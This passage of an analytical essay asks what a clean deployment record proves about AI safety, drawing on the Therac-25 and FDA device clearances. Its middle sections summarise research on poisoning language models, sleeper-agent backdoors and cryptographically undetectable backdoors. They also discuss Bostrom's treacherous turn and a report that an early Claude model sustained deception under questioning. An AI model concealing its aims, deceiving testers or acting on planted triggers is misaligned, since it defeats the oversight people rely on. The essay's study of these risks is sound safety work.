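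The same report covers an 11-month period when filters that should have caught requests for help with biological weapons were off, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it revised its February assessment for the worse. Those exchanges made the safe record look longer while one of the main means of detecting a problem was not working.

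METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

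The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' doubt about detection means that d, the share of serious misbehaviour the monitoring would catch, is unknown. Without knowing d, a period with no observed serious misbehaviour does not support a numerical limit on how often it happens.

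The argument from limited capabilities does not depend on anyone noticing failures. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if nobody is watching, although the argument no longer applies once a more capable model replaces it. The hospital's model can only change the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays, so reading every image promptly and carefully limits the harm from the model's errors, whether or not anyone notices them.

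## Failures that wait for a trigger

Even if the hospital's staff noticed every failure, their record would leave out faults that had not yet caused one. A latent failure is a fault that is present from the start but appears only when a particular condition, its trigger, occurs. Until then, a system with the fault behaves exactly like a system without it.

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose the safety officer thinks there is a 5% chance that her model has a hidden fault that sends any image with a certain rare feature to the back of the queue. If no image in the record had that feature, a faulty model was as likely as a sound one to produce the clean record. Her estimate should stay at 5%, whether the record covers 300 readings or 300,000.

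If the feature does turn up in ordinary use, the record becomes informative, at a rate that depends on how often it turns up:

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 300,000 readings never include it | Chance of the fault after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 readings | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 74% | 3.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 97% | 4.9% |
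| Never | 100% | 5% |

The rule of three remains correct in every row, because a fault that is very rarely triggered adds very little to the past failure rate. But the rate can jump if the trigger becomes more common, as it did when engineers reused Ariane 4's guidance software on the faster Ariane 5. And if an attacker chooses the trigger, its past frequency can't be used to predict how often it will occur.

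### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine had faults that ordinary use eventually triggered. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French partner. Both were versions of older machines that could work without a computer, and both kept those machines' hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from turning on in a dangerous state. The Therac-25 reused software from both, but AECL relied more on that software for safety and left out some of the interlocks. One person had written the program over several years, apparently with very little documentation.

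The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter in its path weakened it heavily. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment.

The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The software had already begun to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not register a correction during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

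The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the patient died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the centre began using it again on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake while treating another patient, who died within three weeks, according to Leveson and Turner. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the fault at will. It occurred only when she edited the prescription quickly, and Hager had to practise before he was fast enough to trigger it himself.

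This trigger probably became more common as operators gained experience. New operators type slowly and rarely finish a correction within eight seconds, so a first year without failures would have been weak evidence that the third year would be safe.

The Therac-20 contained the same fault. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, then the problem stopped for months. People treated it as a nuisance until, after the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced it to the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions. The interlocks had kept the beam off each time. The Therac-20's record of harming nobody therefore depended on the software and the interlocks together, and it did not apply to the Therac-25, from which AECL had removed the interlocks.

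### How much the clean years had proved

Many people trusted the machine because of its history. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure. In February 1986 the company told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the hospital's machine could not have burned a patient and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although AECL had investigated a suspected overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. Leveson and Turner quote a medical physicist who later wrote that the "hitherto excellent record" of such machines had reassured the profession.

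The amount of use did not justify that trust. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the 11 machines had treated patients about 50,000 times before the first accident, and they count this as 50,000 hours of operation. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires six times as many hours without failure. Their estimate rests on assumed working days and patient numbers. Counting an hour for each treatment is also generous, because at 20 patients in an eight-hour day, 50,000 treatments take only about 20,000 hours.

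The rule of three would have given a better warning than AECL's analysis did. After 50,000 treatments without an overdose, it gives an upper bound of about one overdose in 17,000 treatments. On Schäbe and Braband's assumptions, the machines had given about 100,000 treatments by January 1987, six of them overdoses, which is also about one in 17,000. The accidents were consistent with the clean years before them, which had not shown that overdoses were very rare.

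Fixing the fault Hager found did not make the machine safe. Schäbe and Braband describe another, in which a counter occasionally overflowed to zero and the software skipped a safety check. Edward Miller of the FDA pointed out that the machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident, and that testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator's exact timing. The FDA therefore wanted hardware protection as well as corrected software. AECL added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level, which protects patients even from undiscovered software faults.

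Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, revisited the accidents thirty years later and rejected the belief that extensive use makes reused software safer. In her view, safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, and nobody can usefully assign a probability to a specific software flaw. The Therac-20 supports her point about reuse. Her scepticism about probabilities is harder to accept in full, since a simple count of treatments would have shown how little anyone knew about the risk. But a count can limit the probability of failure only if ordinary use would eventually trigger the fault.

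### Poisoned training data

Someone who plants a fault in an AI model can choose a trigger that ordinary users almost never produce. Such a fault is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then does what the attacker wants.

One way to create a backdoor is to poison the training data by adding or altering examples. If some training X-rays that show tumours carry the same small mark and are labelled "healthy", the model may learn to treat the mark as a sign of health. It still learns from the other images to recognise tumours when the mark is absent, so six years of ordinary X-rays would not reveal the problem.

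*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large language model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through that text to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

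The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The models wrote normal text when the trigger phrase was absent.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a finished model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

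These results make poisoning look much more practical, but they do not show that anyone could take over a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies add later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

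### Sleeper agents and later experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into language models, training them to misbehave on a trigger, and then tested whether safety training removed the behaviour. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. A company that used this model in 2023, with the correct year in every prompt, would have had a clean record for the whole year.

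According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), backdoors in these experiments could survive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer although they were not.

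Later experiments have given mixed results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned a backdoor during fine-tuning. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated it at all three model sizes shown.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where preference training left a backdoor from the first stage of training almost unchanged. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. All the later training data was clean, and some of it came from the same public preference dataset the other team had used.

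One backdoor may have disappeared and the other survived because they triggered different behaviours. The first affected answers to harmful requests, which the preference data directly trains a model to refuse. The second made an agent run an attacker's command, which the preference data hardly addresses. If this explanation is right, safety training removes a backdoor mainly when developers happen to train against the behaviour it triggers. The experiments also differed in when the model learned the backdoor, so they cannot show whether this explanation is right.

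Hu and colleagues tested their largest model 32 times on each task that included the trigger. The agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and in 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The attack succeeded more often in larger models. On ordinary tests, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

The ordinary-looking trigger was text that would occur naturally in one organisation's computer systems. An attacker could therefore target one customer without sending that customer anything. A thousand other customers might use the agent for years without a failure, but their record would not protect the target, which could encounter the trigger on its first day of use.

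Some backdoors occasionally activate without their trigger. On versions of the tasks without it, Hu and colleagues' models still produced the malicious command in up to 0.06% of attempts. At that rate, 300,000 uses would include about 180 malicious commands, which a company could find by checking its logs. But on a separate set of standard tasks, the researchers measured a rate of 0.0%, so a clean log would not be strong evidence that a model has no backdoor.

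### Backdoors that no examiner can find

An attacker who controls the training process can in theory do more than one who can only slip documents into the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could add a backdoor, then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

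They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the model from one that an honest firm trained. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take an impossibly long time. They proved that such backdoors exist under these assumptions:

| What the examiner can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Put any inputs to the model and see the outputs | Any model | Nobody can forge a secure digital signature |
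| Read all the parameters and training data | Models that use a method called random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, are hard |
| Read all the parameters and training data | A simple type of neural network with one hidden layer | Finding a hidden, tightly connected group in a random network is hard |

The proof for an examiner who can only query the model relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The firm hides a signature check in the model, and an input triggers the backdoor only if its fine details contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. Further training by the customer may not remove this kind of backdoor.

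A deployment record is a list of inputs and outputs, so this theorem applies to it directly. If an examiner who can choose every input cannot find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original, then a record of the inputs that happened to arrive will not contain one either, unless somebody with the key has used the backdoor. In that case, the bank might eventually notice unusual loans.

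The results for an examiner who can read everything are also a problem for the view that nothing can replace training data documentation. In those constructions, the dishonest firm uses the data it was supposed to use and follows the agreed training method, but tampers with the random numbers that the method requires. Complete and truthful documentation of the data would therefore be the same for the honest model and the backdoored one.

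Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed only that such backdoors are possible, and their strongest results cover much simpler models than a modern chatbot or image reader. They suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the firm trained the model correctly, but this doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

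Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what an attacker can do with poisoned data alone. The attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If the model can learn the rule from those examples through ordinary training, a defender with access to the model and as many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. The result does not cover an attacker who alters the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the parameters.

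This is encouraging for a company that has already caught an attack and collected examples of the trigger, but it does not help the owner of a model with a clean record, because that record contains no such examples. Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstructing the trigger rule, which he distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### What documentation would add

Training data documentation can show who could have tampered with the data. If the hospital's model learned from the archives of four clinics, and a named team labelled the images on a closed system, few people could have poisoned them, but almost anyone could have if the maker had downloaded the images from public websites. The safety officer could reasonably start with a lower probability of a backdoor in the model trained on the clinics' images. A clean record would barely change either probability, so it cannot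 replace the evidence that documentation provides on this question.

But accurate documentation can describe poisoned data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. A developer who lists Wikipedia as a source, with the correct date, has documented the data accurately but may still have collected the attacker's version. Hu and colleagues added poison to FineWeb, a well-known public collection, and much of the poison was ordinary-looking prose. Even someone who examined the data might easily overlook 250 documents among many millions.

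Once someone discovers a trigger, a developer who has kept the data can trace the poisoned examples to their source. Without the data or its records, the hospital would have to rely on tests of the finished model, which can find some backdoors.

The risk also depends on whether anyone has a motive to attack and a way to deliver the trigger. The hospital's model receives images only from the hospital's own scanners, so an attacker would usually need access to a patient, a scanner or the network, and it is hard to see who would benefit from delaying a stranger's X-ray. An agent that reads web pages and emails is much more exposed, because anyone can write text that it may read. Restricting the commands such an agent can run may protect its owner better than another year of use without incident.

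### Behaving well while weak

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a latent failure that can arise without anyone planting it, which he called a "treacherous turn". He imagined an advanced AI system whose aims conflict with those of the people who control it. If the system understands that they would switch it off or retrain it for misbehaving, it has a reason to cooperate until it is strong enough that they can no longer stop it.

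His argument has the same structure as the one about hidden faults. A system that shares its developers' aims behaves well while it is weak, and so does a system with different aims that is waiting for a chance to pursue them. Years of good behaviour are equally likely from both, so they cannot show which one the developers have. The trigger is the system's own judgement that it can succeed, and ordinary use may not produce that judgement until the system has enough power.

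Critics can reply that nobody has shown that any present system is waiting in this way. The argument requires a system that keeps the same aims across many separate conversations, understands its situation and hides its aims almost perfectly. *Sleeper Agents* shows that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but the researchers planted that behaviour, so the experiments do not show that it arises on its own. The unintended actions that Anthropic found in its logs also look more like clumsy attempts to finish a task than like patient concealment.

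There is some evidence of deception in present models. The survey reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. Because the testers caught it, the model was not concealing itself as well as Bostrom's argument requires, but logs and tests can reveal only the deceptions that failed.

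A safe deployment record would be some evidence against a hidden failure if a model waiting for a trigger occasionally slipped. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is concealing its aims, that such a model would slip once in a million conversations, and that people would notice and report 1% of the slips. If the model is concealing its aims, the developer would expect one report in 100 million conversations. There would be about a 37% chance of no reports, so a clean record would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 4%. If a concealing model never slips, the estimate stays at 10%. Nobody knows how often a model that is trying not to slip would do so, and it can't be worked out from the deployment record.

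To decide between the two explanations, a developer needs evidence that would differ between them, such as how the model was trained, what happens inside it, or how it acts when it has reason to believe nobody is watching. Bostrom's argument does not apply to the hospital's model, which only puts images in order and gives no sign of having aims. It matters most for agents whose developers keep making them more capable, because each increase takes the agent further from the conditions its record covers.

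## What happened to medical devices cleared on the history of older ones

Since 1976, American manufacturers have been able to sell most new medical devices after showing that the devices are equivalent to older ones. This process, called 510(k), is the longest real-world test of relying on the history of earlier products.

### A hip with 95 ancestors

A total hip replacement has a stem in the thigh bone, a ball on top of the stem, and a cup in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, the ball and the surface it moves against are both metal. In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced its predicates, and their predicates, back more than fifty years and found 95 devices.

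DePuy itself named seven predicates. In the submission reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, it wrote that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes" to a design the FDA had cleared in 2005. In the 2005 submission, in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, DePuy relied on similarities to three older product lines. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* adds a cup from the 1980s to the lineage.

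| Device | Date | What later devices borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash hips | On sale before 1976 | The metal ball moving against metal |
| Porocoat Lunceford cup | Submitted 1982 | A precedent for the ASR 300 cup |
| Ultima head and sleeves | Cleared 1997 | Sleeves that join the ball to the stem |
| Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup line | Submitted 2000 | A precedent for a metal bearing surface |
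| Transcend hip, by Wright Medical | Submitted 2002 | A precedent for larger metal-on-metal sizes |
| ASR | Cleared 2005 | The one-piece metal cup, with balls of 39 to 55 mm |
| ASR XL | Cleared 2008 | The same design, with balls of 57 to 63 mm |

Neither the 2005 submission nor the 2008 one contained any clinical data. The surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues called this comparison a "split predicate", according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Nobody had to test the combination in patients before surgeons began implanting it.

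The three hips at the start of the chain had a long but poor record of use. Manufacturers had discontinued them well before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. This did not stop the clearance, because DePuy had to compare designs, materials and intended uses but did not have to report how patients with the oldest hips had fared.

### How the registries found the problem

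A national joint registry records each hip operation, the product the surgeon used, and any revision, which is a second operation to replace part or all of the implant. The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The FDA cleared the larger sizes after this warning, and two months later, in September 2008, the registry reported a high rate for the ASR XL. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL needed a revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the product worldwide that August. By then about 93,000 patients had received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

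Patient complaints alone would have been a poor warning, because an ASR hip implant could be shedding metal and failing in a patient who felt no pain, as blood tests later showed.

Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have exposed the problem before the hip went on general sale. If 3% of patients with ordinary hips and 13% of patients with the new one need a revision within five years, a trial with about 115 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the trial would take five years, and patients would have to wait that long for any benefits of a good new hip. The difference was already visible in the Australian registry after nine months, partly because a registry can follow far more patients than a trial.

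DePuy's reliance on other products' histories failed badly. The registry's record of the ASR hip itself did reveal the implant's problems, but only after thousands of people had received it.

The FDA responded slowly. On May 6, 2011, it ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed in patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). The agency began requiring premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips only in 2016, forty years after Congress created that requirement for high-risk devices.

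### Mesh that moved to another part of the body

Surgeons use synthetic mesh to support weak tissue. Mersilene, a polyester mesh, was for hernias. The ProteGen sling, a treatment for urinary incontinence, was cleared as equivalent to Mersilene, and later pelvic meshes were cleared as equivalent to the ProteGen. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out that nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. The ProteGen's maker withdrew it in 1999 because of complications, but those later meshes could stay on sale.

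Carl Heneghan and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced 61 meshes back to two earlier devices, Mersilene and ProteGen. The meshes treat prolapse, a condition in which the bladder, womb or bowel drops into the vagina. Heneghan and colleagues found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. Where researchers later published a randomised trial, it typically appeared about five years after clearance.

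Even a company's own earlier product can be a poor guide to its new one. In 2006 Ethicon introduced the TVT Secur, a sling that surgeons insert through a single cut. The company obtained the new sling's licence with evidence about its older sling, the TVT, which surgeons insert differently, according to *Single incision device (TVT Secur) versus retropubic tension-free vaginal tape device (TVT)*. Ethicon had also tested the new sling's fixation tips in animals but did not publish the results. In 2007 a group of surgeons made a trial of the new sling a research priority because they had so little evidence about it.

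The FDA first warned about complications from transvaginal mesh in October 2008. According to *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants*, the agency concluded in July 2011 that these complications were significantly more common than expected, and that mesh repair of prolapse was no more effective than conventional surgery and led to no better quality of life. It then ordered manufacturers to run studies, but Heneghan and colleagues found that most orders led to no study because the company stopped selling the mesh or changed its intended use. The FDA moved mesh for prolapse into the highest risk class in 2016 and ended its sale for transvaginal repair in 2019.

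Many patients benefited from mesh, and *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* acknowledges that poor surgical technique and the general risks of surgery may explain some of the injuries. The chain of predicates was still a serious weakness because an undetected flaw in one mesh could pass to every product that copied it.

### Studies of recalls

Two disasters cannot show how well the route works in general, so researchers have looked at recalls, in which a manufacturer removes or corrects a product. Class I recalls are the most serious. Class II recalls cover cases where the harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

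*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined the FDA's list of high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of 113 recalled devices, 71% had come through the 510(k) route and 19% had premarket approval, according to *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*, a summary from Zuckerman's own organisation, the National Center for Health Research.

These shares depend on how many devices take each route. The same organisation's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls* adds that only 1% of reviews of new devices involved premarket approval. That 1% accounted for 19% of the serious recalls, so a device with premarket approval was far more likely to have one, probably because premarket approval covers the riskiest products, such as heart valves. A more telling finding is that the researchers thought 12% of the recalled 510(k) devices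 should have gone through premarket approval because their uses were so risky or life-sustaining.

Two studies published together in January 2023 compared 510(k) devices with each other. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) used software to extract the predicates from the documents of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4%) had a Class I or II recall.

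Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), though fewer than 1% of devices were in the first group. Devices with more predicates also had slightly more recalls, which fits the worry about split predicates.

The result for predicate age is less expected. A device's chance of a recall was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the age of its newest predicate. FDA leaders had wanted manufacturers to choose newer predicates, but this finding does not support that preference. One possible explanation is that old predicates are common among simple products that hardly change.

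In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Manufacturers had used 104 of the recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

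### What the recall studies cannot show

A ratio of 6.4 could arise just because some types of device are recalled more often than others, so choosing a different predicate would not necessarily prevent five recalls out of six. Suppose one device in ten is an infusion pump with a 10% chance of a serious recall, and the rest are bandages with a 0.1% chance. Companies compare new pumps with old pumps and new bandages with old bandages. Even if a predicate's recall has no influence on the new device, about 9% of devices with recalled predicates will be recalled, compared with 1% of the others, because nearly all the recalled predicates are pumps.

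Kadakia and colleagues used matched controls to reduce this problem, but matching accounts only for the characteristics that researchers match on. Everhart and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and report associations, not causes.

Recalls also reflect how well companies detect problems, since a careful company may recall both an old device and its successor while a careless competitor recalls neither. Many devices have little independent research that could reveal a problem. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a study of 1,000 randomly sampled devices cleared through the 510(k) route, of which only 17.5% had published research.

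These weaknesses limit what we can conclude about cause from the studies, but a predicate's recall is still a useful warning. A buyer who sees that a new pump was cleared based on its similarity to a recalled one has good reason to ask what changed.

### The reply that serious recalls are rare

Supporters of the route point out that most cleared devices are never recalled for a serious danger. In 2023 the FDA compared fewer than 150 recalls in five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the route, or about one recall for every 800 devices, according to the National Center for Health Research's *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*.

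The comparison is too favourable because it divides five years of recalls by about four decades of clearances. Roughly 3,200 devices are cleared a year, or 16,000 in five years, and 150 recalls is almost 1% of that. In Cardiovascular Business' *Most recalled cardiovascular devices gained FDA approval*, Kadakia also puts the share of all FDA-authorised devices with Class I recalls at 1%, but adds that these recalls affect millions of patients.

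The answer also depends heavily on which recalls are counted. Everhart and colleagues included Class II recalls and found that about one device in nine had been recalled. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (UNI FEMORAL)* (2011) attributes the ASR XL recall to "Device Design" but puts it in Class II. Counting only Class I recalls would therefore leave out the ASR XL, a hip implant that had to be revised within five years in more than one patient in eight.

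The record of the stricter route gives supporters a better argument. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved over a decade had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation*. The researchers found no consistent link between those recalls and the clinical evidence manufacturers had submitted before sale. Even devices with extensive evidence before sale still need to be monitored in use.

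### AI devices and their predicates

In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023), Urs Muehlematter and colleagues mapped the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, meaning the older devices cited to support their clearance. More than a third of the AI devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task also changed frequently along the chain of predicates.

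A program that lets a radiologist measure a lump by hand might be the predicate for one that finds lumps automatically. Because the older program wasn't trained on images, even ten years of safe use would provide no evidence about whether the new program's training images included enough small lumps or enough women.

A newer count shows little change. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) covers the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. The manufacturers of those 159 relied on 141 different main predicates, and 50 of these predicates (35%) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Some of the 50 may be AI devices that the list omits.

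The predicates that AI devices were compared with had a median age of only 2.2 years. Even if manufacturers had to report how their predicates performed in use, half could offer about two years of experience at most.

### Early recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

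They then checked whether the FDA's public summaries described any clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on patients or their past data. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries described none, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. For instance, if 4% of the devices with described validation had a recall, about 10% of the others would have had one. They adjusted for specialty, period of clearance and type of manufacturer.

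Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push them to launch early. Their products may also be in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence that validation matters. It followed 903 AI devices up to August 2024, and 43 of them had recalls. Devices without information on clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to about 250% higher. The two studies point in the same direction, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

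Neither study isolates failures of the AI itself. An "AI device" can be a whole scanner, and 27 of the 182 events that Lee and colleagues counted involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to come from a trained model. Their count also excludes software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it would miss a faulty model replaced through such an update.

Recall data give some support to people who trust a long record. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of AI devices go a year without a recall, 93.5% go three years and 91.8% go five. The yearly risk of a first recall falls from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% in the second and third, and 0.9% in the fourth and fifth. A device that has gone five years without a recall is likely to be safer than a new one, at least if people still look for faults as carefully as they did at the start.

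### What the FDA has changed

US law still lets a manufacturer use a recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA has formally removed the device from the market or a court has found that the device violated certain rules. Joseph Ross of Yale, who worked on two of the recall studies, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that Congress must act to close this loophole.

The FDA has tried persuasion instead. In September 2023 it published a draft, the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, with four recommendations. Manufacturers should prefer a predicate that:

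- reached the market with well-established test methods
- performs at least as safely and as well as expected
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use
- has had no recall related to its design

The second and third recommendations are an improvement, because a manufacturer following them would have to look at the predicate's record of use as well as its design. DePuy would have had to consider what the Australian registry had reported about the ASR in 2007.

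But the draft is not binding, and FDA staff explained in a webinar that it would not change the legal standard for equivalence. It was still not final in early 2026, when an FDA agenda had it on an "Under Construction List". Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include guidance on AI and surgical robots.

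For AI devices, the FDA has done more about changes to a device than about the older devices its clearance relied on. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", according to Yoo (2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model and how it will test each new version. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale.

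### How far the comparison applies to an old AI system

The hip and mesh histories are evidence against judging one product by another's record. The hospital's 300,000 readings come from the same model the safety officer has to assess, so the ASR's failure does not count directly against them. If the hospital has followed up its patients, its evidence is closer to the Australian registry's than to DePuy's.

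This changes if a supplier offers the hospital a retrained model. The supplier may describe it as the same product with a few thousand extra training images, much as DePuy described the ASR XL as the same hip in more sizes. The retrained model is then like a new device, with the old model as its predicate. The comparison may be even less reliable than it was for the hip, because an engineer can measure two metal balls and see that one is larger, but cannot list everything that retraining has changed in a model. A plan for testing each new version would give the hospital better evidence than the shared name.

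A safety record is less reliable for hip implants than for software in one respect. Metal joints wear, so one that has worked well for five years may still fail in the sixth. An unchanged model's record stays relevant as long as its patients and scanners do not change much.

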